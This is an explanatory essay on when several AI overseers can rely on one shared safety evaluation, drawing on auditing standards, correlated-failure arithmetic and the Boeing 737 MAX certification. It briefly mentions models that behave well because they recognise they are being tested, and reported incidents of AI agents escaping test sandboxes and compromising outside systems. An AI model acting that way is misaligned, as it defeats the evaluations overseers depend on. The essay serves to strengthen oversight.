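# When one AI safety evaluation can be relied on by several overseers

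## What it means to rely on another party's evaluation

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, or of the safeguards around it, that yields evidence about risk. One kind is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose an independent evaluator spends a month testing whether a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) can break into corporate networks without human help, and concludes that it cannot. A regulator in a US state has to decide whether the developer has dealt adequately with catastrophic risks, a regulator abroad whether banks there may connect the model to their systems, and a certifier whether to put its mark on a product that runs on the model. All three ask for the evaluator's report and would rather not spend another month on the same question.

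An overseer relies on another party's evaluation when it uses that evaluation in place of some or all of the work it would otherwise do itself. An overseer is any body that must reach its own judgement on an AI system, such as a regulator, a certifier, a government institute or an auditor with a statutory duty. A shared evaluation is one that two or more overseers rely on. Sharing saves a great deal of effort, but if the evaluator got the answer wrong, every overseer that relied on the evaluation gets it wrong too.

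### What an evaluation consists of

NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted guidance on benchmark tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the guidance's three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The evaluator makes several choices during these stages, and anyone who later uses the report also accepts those choices.

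Evaluators often test a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model that the developer supplies before release. The version that customers get may have had more training, or may run behind filters that the checkpoint lacked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the models and the software around them.

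Relying on an evaluation also means relying on its task set, which for the hacking question might be sixty practice networks with planted weaknesses. Whether success on these predicts success against real, defended networks is a question of validity, which is whether a test measures what its user takes it to measure. Validity therefore depends on the user, and the sixty networks could suit the state regulator's question quite well but the foreign regulator's badly, because the foreign regulator cares about banking software.

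Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort used to bring out what a model can do in a test. It matters most when the result is reassuring, because a model that fails with a plain prompt and ten minutes may succeed with better tools and a day. A failure therefore shows only that the model could not do the task with the elicitation used. Agents, which are models that act over many steps, complicate this further. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from the international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent tests because they raise extra questions about scaffolding (the software through which a model uses tools) and the sandbox (the closed computing environment where the test runs).

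Scoring turns the model's behaviour into numbers. A program can check whether the model captured a hidden file, while human experts or another AI model grade more open-ended tasks. The last step, drawing a conclusion, takes judgement, because a success rate of 22% on sixty practice networks does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. The institutes' guidance does not cover the interpretation of results at all. NIST conceded in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it asked for comments on its draft, that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". An overseer cannot yet trust an AI evaluation by its name, as a doctor can trust a standard blood test, and has to look at how the evaluator ran it.

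### Who the overseers are

Several overseers can work in the same country. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four regulators, and its paper *AI Assurance* (2025) describes how third-party testing could bear on the work of each. Ofcom, the communications regulator, wants online services to assess whether their algorithms spread illegal content. The Information Commissioner's Office is interested in tests of statistical accuracy and bias, and in where personal data flow. The Competition and Markets Authority looks for tools that mislead consumers, for instance with wrong prices. The Financial Conduct Authority wants fair outcomes for financial firms' customers, and it holds firms responsible regardless of any assurance they have bought. One company could face all four regulators over a single AI system. The hacking report would be of some use to each regulator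 but would not give any of them all the information it needs.

Some overseers work mainly on something other than AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) locates the United Arab Emirates' strongest evaluation duties in central bank guidance, under which licensed financial institutions arrange yearly outside reviews of their AI suppliers' cybersecurity. The survey distinguishes testing, which produces evidence about what a model does, from certification and audit, which check a claim someone has already made. A certifier may therefore not have run any test of its own.

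### Three strengths of reliance

Regulators of medicines and medical devices have practised reliance for decades and have established terms for it. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, defines reliance as an authority giving "significant weight" to somebody else's assessment while remaining independent, responsible and accountable for its own decision. This definition allows many degrees of reliance, and for AI evaluations it helps to distinguish three.

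The weakest form of reliance is treating the result as one piece of evidence among several. The state regulator considers the hacking report along with the developer's own tests, a file of past incidents and a consultant's opinion. An error in the report makes a wrong decision more likely, but the other evidence may offset it.

In a stronger form of reliance, the evaluation replaces part of the overseer's own testing. The foreign regulator accepts the results on corporate networks, skips those tests, and spends its time on the banking software that the evaluator did not test. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority does this with medical devices, according to IMDRF. It shortens its review if a recognised foreign regulator has already approved a device, but it can ask for more information and makes the final decision. An overseer can also repeat a sample of the evaluator's work to check whether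 the results match. Financial auditors call this re-performance, and their rules also require them to assess the other party's competence (the skill to do the particular work well) and objectivity (freedom from interests or pressures that would bias the result).

In the strongest form of reliance, the overseer accepts the result as sufficient for a decision. For example, a certifier reads that the model cannot break into networks and issues the certificate. The counterpart in medical regulation is recognition, in which one authority accepts another's decision without further assessment. According to WHO's 2020 consultation draft *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products*, recognition usually requires formal and binding legal provisions.

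An overseer can move from weak to strong reliance without noticing. If the state regulator lists the hacking report among six documents it considered, and the other five don't cover hacking, it has accepted the report as sufficient on hacking, even if its decision letter implies otherwise.

Reliance can also run in a chain. Suppose the foreign regulator accepts the certifier's mark, and a neighbouring country then accepts the foreign regulator's approval. This is cascaded reliance, in which each party accepts the previous party's conclusion without checking the work beneath it. The result is a certificate and two approvals that all depend on one test, which none of the three bodies has examined. WHO advises against this practice and says reliance should rest on the original assessment, never on a decision that itself came from relying on someone else. It also wants the relying authority to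 verify "sameness", meaning that the product it is considering has the same essential characteristics as the one the first authority assessed. This is harder to verify for AI models than for pills, because the models change from month to month under the same name.

### The case for sharing

Good evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the pool of auditors quickly, without losing quality, among the most urgent challenges in the field. The law also creates little demand for them. Of the 136 provisions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 90 involve self-assessment and only 30 allow an independent third party. Governments have built some capacity of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best known of these bodies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second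 Act* that it has counterparts in ten other countries. But the institute hires from the same small pool of specialists as the AI companies, at lower salaries.

Access to the models is even scarcer. The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, a gap that *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists. The institute therefore depends on goodwill. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, summarised reports from late September 2026 that the institute would not get new models from either company to test. The US government had asked developers not to share models with the institute before release. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story published in The Straits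 Times. If an institute with that standing can lose its access within weeks, a smaller regulator has little hope of getting any, and its realistic choice is to use somebody else's evaluation or have none.

Some tests are also dangerous to run. The Commons committee mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes another incident, in which OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Repeating such a test creates another chance of escape, quite possibly at an organisation with weaker containment than the first.

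Another argument for reliance is that it would reduce the burden on developers. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that do not know which of the growing number of AI rules and standards to follow, or which checking firm to hire for each rule. Device regulators make a similar argument for reliance, particularly for small and medium-sized companies. Developers have the most interest in making this argument, and it carries a known risk of lowering standards. Howell and Ifayemi, in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, favour consistent documentation across borders because it would support international auditing, but they warn against settling on the lowest common denominator. A shared evaluation could be weakened in the same way if its sponsors reduce it to whatever every overseer will accept.

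### What a shared error costs

Sharing one test among several overseers can make it more likely that a danger goes undetected. Suppose, for illustration, that a test has a 0.2 probability of missing a danger that exists. If three overseers each run their own test, and the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss the danger is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one in 125. If all three use a single shared test, the chance is 0.2, or one in five, which is 25 times as high.

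No single overseer feels this loss. A regulator that would have run one test with a miss rate of 0.2 is no worse off for reading somebody else's test with the same miss rate. What disappears is the second and third chance for anyone to notice, and those chances belonged to the whole group of overseers. Each can therefore decide quite sensibly to rely, and the group ends up with much less assurance, the justified confidence that evidence gives an overseer in a claim. (The sum also assumes that an overseer who finds the danger tells the others. If it keeps quiet, separate tests protect much less.)

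The figure of 0.008 overstates the benefit of separate testing, though, because tests by different people seldom fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 chance of failing. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if they are independent, and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. Engineers call the cases in between common-cause failures, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define as multiple failures from one shared cause. The nuclear industry led the way in modelling them because they defeat backup systems. The usual tool is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to auditing AI systems.

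Write b for that share. For three tests, a good approximation of the probability P that all of them miss the danger is

P = bm + ((1 − b)m)³

The first term, bm, is the chance that a common cause makes every test miss at once. The second term is the cube of (1 − b)m, the chance that one test misses for reasons of its own, so it gives the chance that all three do. With b = 0.5 the sum is 0.1 + 0.001, or about 0.10. Separate testing still halves the chance of a miss compared with one shared test, but it doesn't cut it by a factor of 25. A fourth or a tenth test of the same kind would hardly help, since P cannot fall below bm.

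Separate AI evaluations can be wrong for the same reasons. Evaluators may draw on the same public task sets or grade with the same model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have had no access to a developer's live internal systems and have typically tested checkpoints through an API, the interface through which outside software calls a model. Evaluators who work this way all miss whatever the API doesn't expose. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, could also distort every evaluator's results in the same way. Even people who work independently can fail on the same hard problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

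Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI graders make the same mistakes. Nine language models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item, and the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's formulas, Kohli's average error rate and correlation imply a b of about 0.5, while the 51 unanimous failures imply one nearer 0.16. The gap shows how crude Ghanem and Al-Bander's model is, and labelling sentences is very different from testing for dangerous capabilities. Better language models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate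 models had more correlated errors.

Sharing also frees resources. Suppose the three overseers pool their staff, money and access to run one thorough evaluation, and this cuts the miss rate from 0.2 to 0.05.

| Arrangement | Chance that the danger goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Three independent tests, m = 0.2 | 0.008 |
| One pooled test, m = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Three tests with half their misses from a common cause, m = 0.2 | 0.10 |
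| One ordinary shared test, m = 0.2 | 0.2 |

The pooled test performs better than the three correlated tests but worse than the three independent ones. With these figures, pooled and separate testing perform equally well when b is about 0.23. That value is within the range Kohli's data suggest, so overseers cannot decide whether to share from the arithmetic alone.

The value of pooling depends largely on why tests miss dangers. If the usual reason is that testers had too little time or skill to elicit the model's capabilities, pooling addresses the cause, and a miss rate of 0.05 is a reasonable hope. If the usual reason is that the developer supplied the wrong version, or that the model behaved well because it recognised the test, a bigger team doing the same thing will miss the danger again. A small second check that fails for different reasons is then more useful than its own miss rate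 suggests. If its errors were independent of the pooled test's, even a check that misses half of all dangers would reduce the combined miss rate from 0.05 to 0.025.

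## Financial auditing: the rules for using another auditor's work

Financial auditors have relied on other people's work for decades, and their standards specify when they may do so. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions large enough to mislead the people who use the accounts. A big company may have warehouses in thirty countries and an internal department that checks the books all year. No single team can check everything in a company that size, so auditors also use checks that others have already done.

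The rules depend on who did the work. Internal auditors work for the company under audit. Component auditors examine part of a corporate group under the main auditor's direction, and often belong to another firm. In other cases, another firm has already finished a separate job for somebody else, and the auditor wants to use the result. An overseer using an AI evaluator's report is usually in this last position, but this section starts with internal auditors because the rules on them are the most concrete.

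### When auditors may use internal auditors' work

The international rules are in ISA 610, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Australia's version, the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2023), reproduces them with one main change, a ban on direct assistance, in which internal auditors carry out tests under the external auditor's supervision. Before using the internal auditors' finished work, the external auditor must evaluate their objectivity, their competence, and whether they work in a systematic and disciplined way.

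The external auditor judges the internal audit department's objectivity mostly by how the company has organised it. The auditor looks at whether the internal auditors report to the board or to the managers whose work they check, and whether the board oversees their hiring and pay. The auditor also considers whether they run any of the operations they audit, and whether management restricts what they may tell the external auditor. Reporting to management significantly threatens the department's objectivity, so a department that does so needs other safeguards to offset the threat.

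Competence covers the internal audit department's resources, training and technical knowledge. A systematic approach means documented procedures, supervision and quality control. If the department works without these, the external auditor cannot rely on its checks and has to test them as part of the company's own controls.

Failure on any one of the three tests bars the external auditor from using the work. The AUASB adds that strong objectivity cannot compensate for a lack of competence, or the other way round. The same rule applies in the United States under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. AS 2201 covers audits of internal control over financial reporting, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. It defines competence as the understanding and knowledge needed to perform the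 assigned tasks ably, and objectivity as the ability to perform them "impartially and with intellectual honesty". The auditor may make more use of a person's work the more they have of both, but should not use it at all if either is low.

A made-up example shows why this makes sense. Suppose a tester has a 0.9 chance of finding a danger that exists, and a 0.3 chance of reporting it candidly once found. The overseer then learns of the danger with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Replacing the tester with one who always finds the danger but is no more candid raises that only to 0.3. A tester needs both skill and candour, because improving one does little when the other is low.

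Under AS 2201, the auditor may also use work by company staff other than internal auditors, and by outside parties working under the direction of management or the audit committee (the board members who oversee the audit). An AI evaluator that a developer has hired and instructed would be in much the same position as those outside parties. To judge the evaluator's objectivity, an auditor would still ask who chose it, who pays it and who can stop it from publishing, even though it is a separate organisation.

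The PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Internal Audit Function*, an older text of the standard now numbered AS 2605, lists three sources an auditor can use to find these things out: past experience with the department, discussions with managers, and any recent quality review by outsiders. The auditor also considers whether to test that the arrangements work in practice, since a reporting line to the board helps little if the board never reads the reports.

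### How much of the work they may use

Even when internal auditors pass the three tests, ASA 610 requires the external auditor to make all the significant judgements in the audit. The external auditor must also do more of the work directly when it involves more judgement, when the risk of misstatement is higher, and when the internal auditors are less competent or less objective.

Internal auditors can do work such as watching a stock count or tracing transactions through the accounting system. The external auditor still assesses risk, decides whether the tests were sufficient, and evaluates major accounting estimates. According to the AUASB, unless the risk is low, the internal auditors' work is unlikely to be enough on its own, and the external auditor will need to run some tests too.

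The older PCAOB text gives examples from both ends of the range. The existence of cash might carry little risk and need little judgement, so the auditor may not need to test it directly after considering the internal auditors' results. But when an asset's value depends on a large accounting estimate, the auditor always has to do some testing, no matter how good the internal auditors are.

If the auditors' rule were applied to AI evaluations, an overseer could take an automatic count of captured files from the evaluator's report. The overseer would have to judge for itself whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit the capability and whether the resulting success rate is tolerable.

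ASA 610 also guards against gradual over-reliance. After planning which pieces of work to use, the external auditor must consider whether using all of them would still leave it sufficiently involved in the audit, since it alone is responsible for the opinion. Each use might be reasonable on its own even if the total is too much. The state regulator in the earlier hacking example listed six documents, but had only one on hacking. It could have caught its mistake by asking this question for each topic.

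### Checking the work by repeating some of it

Once the external auditor has decided what to use, it reads the internal auditors' reports and discusses the work with them. It then tests whether they planned, supervised and documented the work properly, whether they had enough evidence, and whether their conclusions match their results. It can do this partly by asking questions, watching the internal auditors at work and reading their files, but the standard also requires it to re-perform some of the work.

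In re-performance, the external auditor can examine the same items again, or similar items that the internal auditors never looked at if the originals are no longer available. The AUASB considers re-performance more persuasive than the other checks. It doesn't have to cover every area, but the external auditor is more likely to concentrate it where the internal auditors used more judgement and where the risk is higher. The external auditor must also ask afterwards whether its earlier view of the internal audit department still holds. An error found in re-performance may therefore be a reason to stop using the internal auditors' work as well as to correct a figure.

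Neither the Australian standard nor the older PCAOB text gives a number of items to repeat. Simple probability gives a rough idea. Suppose a share f of the results is wrong, and the relying party re-runs k items chosen at random. Each item has a probability of 1 − f of being right, so the chance that all k are right is (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one wrong result is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

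If 5% of the results are wrong, checking 59 randomly chosen items gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). Checking ten gives only about a 40% chance. The number of items needed rises quickly as errors become rarer.

| Share of results that are wrong | Items to re-run for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

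The formula assumes a large set of results. In a small set, each result checked leaves noticeably fewer where an error could be. If the evaluator used sixty practice networks and recorded the wrong result on three of them, an overseer would need to re-run 38 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. That is fewer than the 59 the formula gives, but still well over half of the original work.

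The calculation is also valid only if the overseer draws the sample. If the evaluator picks the transcripts, it can pick good ones, and 59 clean transcripts are then very weak evidence. Even an honest evaluator might send the tidiest cases. The overseer has to choose the sample itself from a complete list of the test runs, including the abandoned ones.

A third assumption is that a re-run can expose the error. Suppose the evaluator's scoring program counts some successful break-ins as failures. A person who reads the transcripts can notice this, but an overseer who runs the same program again will get the same wrong scores. If a re-run exposes a wrong result only half the time, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − 0.5f)ᵏ. At f = 5%, the chance of finding at least one wrong result by re-running 59 items falls from 95% to about 78%, and it takes 119 items to restore it. Evaluation awareness can also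 cause a re-run to repeat a wrong result.

Random sampling can also miss an important error if it is rare. If an evaluator overlooked a successful break-in in just one of 1,000 runs, a random sample of 59 runs has about a 6% chance of including that run. This is a good reason for auditors to concentrate on risky areas. An overseer can combine the two approaches by sampling at random from the runs where the grader had to use judgement.

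Overseers that share an evaluation can also share the re-performance. If 5% of results are wrong, one overseer that re-runs 20 items has a 64% chance of finding an error. Three overseers that each draw their own 20 and tell one another what they find have about a 95% chance between them, but they have no chance if each assumes that another has done the checking.

### Directing another firm's work

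In an audit of a corporate group, the group auditor may involve another firm as a component auditor before the work starts. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) governs these audits. The group auditor decides which parts of the group need work and who will do it. It then directs and supervises the component auditors, reviews their work, and evaluates their conclusions. Component auditors count as members of its team. Using them saves effort, and they often know the local law, language and business practices better than the group auditor does.

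The danger ISA 600 describes in this arrangement is that a component auditor could miss a misstatement and the group auditor could then fail to notice the miss. Supervision and review are meant to make the second failure less likely. A group auditor that only collects signed reports gives up its chance to catch the error. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), which applies similar ideas to sustainability reports, says that a component practitioner's report alone, without evidence of direction, supervision or review, is not sufficient involvement.

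US rules have moved the same way. CAQ (2024) describes amendments under which the lead auditor must take a larger part in the work of any other firms on the audit and assess that work more closely. They apply to fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB OKs Changes in the Oversight of Audits Involving Outside Auditors* adds that the lead auditor should get written affirmations that the others followed its instructions, and should direct them to supply certain documents about their work. In an audit with several tiers, one outside firm may help the lead auditor check on another firm further down. This looks like the start of cascaded reliance, but the lead auditor can still ask to see what the lowest-tier firms did.

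All of this depends on access. Before accepting the job, the partner in charge of a group audit must determine whether the team can reasonably expect to get sufficient evidence. The group's managers must also agree to provide all the relevant information they know of and unrestricted access to the people in the group whom the auditors need to question. If the managers restrict the auditor so severely that it could not form an opinion, the auditor must turn the job down, or withdraw where the law allows.

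### Using work that another firm has already finished

An auditor cannot direct or supervise another auditor's work once it is finished. The most recent rules for that situation come from sustainability reporting, in which companies publish figures such as their greenhouse gas emissions. A manufacturer's figures may include emissions from a haulage company it does not control. The haulage company may already have paid another firm to check its numbers, and dozens of its customers may want to use the result of that check.

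The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) deals with this directly. It uses the word "practitioner" for the firm doing the checking, since that firm need not consist of accountants. A practitioner that wants to use another firm's work must first determine whether it can be sufficiently involved in that work. If it can, it supervises the other firm as part of its own team. Otherwise, it must do the following:

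- comply with the ethical rules on using the other firm's work, which may include rules on independence;
- evaluate whether the other firm is competent for the practitioner's purposes;
- evaluate whether the nature, scope and objectives of the work suit those purposes;
- determine whether the resulting evidence is adequate for them.

The repeated reference to the practitioner's own purposes matters for shared evaluations because an evaluation's validity depends on who is using it. In the hacking example, the banking regulator and the state regulator would each have to assess whether the evaluation is adequate for their own purposes.

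According to the guide, a practitioner can't simply rely on another firm's report, because they can't assume the firm did adequate work without knowing anything about it. The guide says practitioners are more likely to find the other firm's work competent and suitable but insufficient by itself, in which case they can add their own tests.

One of the guide's examples shows how much checking this might involve. A practitioner wants to use another firm's report on a transport supplier's emissions, where the risk of misstatement is fairly high. The practitioner knows the other firm from earlier work and is satisfied with its competence. It meets online with the firm's senior staff to discuss what they did, and gets a summary of their procedures and findings, including the errors they found. In a second call, they discuss the main assumptions and judgements. The practitioner then decides that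 it doesn't need the underlying files. An overseer could do the same with an AI evaluator in a few days, provided the evaluator was willing to talk and the developer let it.

Auditors need to check the work they use even when it comes from their own firm. In another example, a New York team wants to use emissions work that its firm's Los Angeles office finished months earlier. Because the New York team did not help plan or supervise that work, it applies the same requirements as it would to an outside firm's work. It also arranges to be involved in the next year's work from the beginning.

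ISSA 5000 has a special rule for "one-to-many" reports, which a practitioner writes for many users along a supply chain. The IAASB modelled the idea on existing reports about service organisations, companies that run systems or processes for other companies. Each user's practitioner must evaluate whether the report describes procedures and results that suit their purposes, and whether the standard used for the report was adequate. A report that gave only a conclusion would not meet this requirement, because it would contain no procedures or results to evaluate.

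A one-to-many report may also depend on controls that its users are supposed to have. If a user lacks them, the IAASB considers that that user's practitioner would probably be unable to use the report and would need other evidence. Similarly, an AI evaluator might find a model acceptably safe provided that whoever deploys it restricts its internet access. An overseer of a company that gives the model open internet access could not use that finding, even if the evaluation was flawless.

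If the other firm refuses to talk, or confidentiality prevents it from sharing information, the practitioner will probably have no basis for judging the firm's work. It then has to look for evidence elsewhere and, if it finds none, consider whether to report a limit on the scope of what it could check. The IAASB and IESBA's *Frequently Asked Questions Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) explains that, for sustainability work of the same public interest as a financial audit, a practitioner must also confirm, or otherwise be satisfied, that another firm was independent before using its assurance work. (IESBA writes international ethics rules for accountants.) For a company elsewhere in the supply chain, a statement of independence in the other firm's report may be enough.

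These rules are so new that there is little practice to learn from. They apply to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, although early adoption is possible. The IAASB wrote them partly because it expected one-to-many reports to develop. The rules set out how each user should judge the report for itself, but they don't require a user that finds an error to warn the others, which is a gap that matters when several overseers rely on one AI safety evaluation.

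### Taking full responsibility or naming the other auditor

An auditor that uses somebody else's work usually still takes full responsibility for its own opinion. Under ASA 610, the external auditor has sole responsibility for its opinion, and using internal auditors' work does not reduce that responsibility. The partner in charge of a group audit likewise remains responsible under ISA 600. In sustainability work, the IAASB advises practitioners to word any reference to another firm carefully, so that readers don't think it reduces the practitioner's responsibility.

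Under the PCAOB's *AS 1206*, a lead auditor in the US may instead divide responsibility with another accounting firm that has audited part of the company. The other firm has to confirm in writing that it is independent and properly licensed, and state that it followed PCAOB standards. The lead auditor must establish that the firm knows the relevant rules and make sure that someone tests how the company combined the two sets of accounts.

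The lead auditor's report then names the other firm and states how much of the company that firm audited, for example as a percentage of total assets and revenue. In the model wording, the lead auditor's opinion on those amounts is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". Under the earlier US standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1205*, such a reference showed how the auditors divided responsibility and did not qualify the opinion (state a reservation about it). If the lead auditor doubts the other firm's qualifications or work, it cannot divide responsibility this way. It must do the necessary work itself, qualify its opinion, disclaim an opinion (decline to give one), or withdraw.

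An auditor that takes full responsibility for another firm's work has a strong reason to check it, but readers of the audit report may never learn that another firm was involved. If the two firms divide responsibility, the report shows that the lead auditor relied on another firm. However, the lead auditor does not supervise that firm's work, so nobody checks that part of the accounts a second time. CPA Practice Advisor reports that, according to the PCAOB, auditors seldom divide responsibility.

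AI overseers could draw on both. A regulator could accept full responsibility for its decision and still name the evaluation it used and list the questions on which it had no other evidence. If three regulators relied on the same test, anyone comparing their decisions could then see this and would be less likely to mistake the three approvals for separate confirmations.

### Which rules regulators can follow

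Auditors can insist on access because they can refuse the job. A regulator usually has to decide about an AI system even if it can't see the evaluator's files, and it may have no legal right to see them. This difference affects some of the auditing rules much more than others.

The auditing rule of retained responsibility applies even if a regulator has no access, but it will change the regulator's behaviour only if a court, a legislature or the public can later ask why it believed the report. A regulator can also judge much of an evaluator's competence and objectivity from outside, by asking who appointed and paid it, whether the developer could edit its findings, and what its earlier work was like. If the report describes the test properly, the regulator can decide whether the test answers the question it needs answered.

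An auditor can ask whether another firm followed recognised auditing standards and can look up what those standards require. AI evaluation has no settled standards yet, so a regulator learns much less from a statement that an evaluator followed "best practice" than an auditor learns from a similar statement about another firm. An AI evaluation report therefore needs to contain more detail.

The most serious difficulty comes from the rule that auditors should do more of the work themselves when it involves more judgement or risk. Tests for dangerous capabilities involve a lot of judgement and very high stakes, so under this rule overseers would rely least on other evaluators' results for these tests. Yet few overseers have the staff, model access or secure facilities to run them. The rule might still be right, in which case an overseer without these resources cannot reach a well-founded judgement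 on such risks from someone else's report alone.

Direction, supervision and the review of files all require access. Re-performance requires either the evaluator's transcripts or the model itself, but a regulator can partly avoid this requirement by examining similar items, as auditors may. Once a developer has released a model to the public, the regulator can write a few new tasks and run them on the public version. Differences in safeguards between that version and the one the evaluator tested may complicate the comparison, but the regulator chooses its own sample and needs nobody's permission. It could also follow the New York team's example and arrange in advance to take part in the next evaluation.

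A regulator that can do none of this but still has to decide on a model could follow a precedent from the auditing standards. Sometimes management blocks the evidence an auditor needs for a group audit, but the law forbids the auditor to decline or withdraw. ISA 600 then requires the auditor to do as much of the audit as it can and disclaim an opinion on the accounts. The regulator could likewise state publicly that it has no basis for a view on the model's hacking ability, and then set conditions that would be sensible if the reassuring report turned out to be wrong.

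## Boeing 737 MAX: one aircraft approval accepted around the world

An aviation authority can keep an aircraft out of service until it gets the evidence it wants, and the larger authorities employ engineers and test pilots who can check that evidence. Few AI overseers have both that power and that expertise. Yet authorities in the United States, Canada, Europe and Brazil all missed a dangerous fault in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls when they approved the aircraft. A Lion Air MAX flying from Jakarta crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

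The fault was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX, which had larger engines than earlier 737s, tended to pitch up in certain conditions. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS but needs it to comply fully with handling rules. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wings met the air. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and the crews could not fully counter the repeated nose-down commands that followed.

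### How the approval spread

Boeing's engineers first analysed how each system could fail and how serious the results would be. Boeing employees authorised to act for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then decided whether much of the design complied with the rules, a practice known as delegated certification. The FAA supervised these employees, assessed the parts it had not delegated, and certified the aircraft in March 2017. EASA approved it the same month and Canada followed in June. ANAC, Brazil's regulator, published its evaluation in January 2018.

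An FAA certificate does not entitle an aircraft to fly for airlines in other countries, because each country is responsible for the aircraft on its own register. Agreements between governments set out how far one authority may rely on another's certificate. The US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, compared the FAA's procedures with those of five large markets. Its report, *Aviation Certification* (2024), describes three routes to approval, two of which are called validation, which in aviation means reviewing another authority's certificate.

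| Route | Typical product | What the importing authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Lowest risk, such as a small change to an approved design | Relies on the original certificate and does no review |
| Streamlined validation | Higher risk, but with no need for further tests | Reads the application and does minimal technical review, within 15 to 45 working days under four of the five agreements |
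| Technical validation | New designs and new technology | Examines parts of the design against its own rules, with no fixed deadline |

Even in a technical validation, the importing authority examines only the areas it considers risky and relies on the original certificate for the rest. The manufacturer and the home authority propose which route to use and supply the description of the design, so the importing authority needs their help to identify those areas. EASA and the Canadian regulator, Transport Canada, both did their own technical work on the MAX under earlier versions of these procedures.

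### From Boeing's analysis to the FAA's certificate

After the second crash, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. JATR's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it gave the FAA.

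One reason was a rule that let Boeing and the FAA concentrate on the parts of a modified aircraft that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The MAX was the fourth generation of a design first certified in 1967. MCAS was new, but the sensors it relied on were the same as on the previous model and worked as before. Nobody had to re-examine them, even though a false reading could now make MCAS push the nose down. JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule.

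Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During development, it extended the system to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not consistently update the safety analyses.

Part of Boeing's analysis depended on a doubtful estimate of how quickly pilots respond to a malfunction. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed a pilot one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. MCAS could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, at 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds. Boeing assumed a pilot could cope with that much movement. JATR found no studies that supported the guidance, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer. A checker who repeated Boeing's calculation would have got the same answer, and finding the error required timing ordinary airline pilots in a simulator.

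JATR also questioned how Boeing showed that the probability of a hazardous MCAS failure was no more than 1 in 10 million, as required. Boeing's calculation included a 1-in-1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions at the time, so MCAS itself could have a failure probability as high as 1 in 10,000. JATR thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing test flights and did not belong in this calculation.

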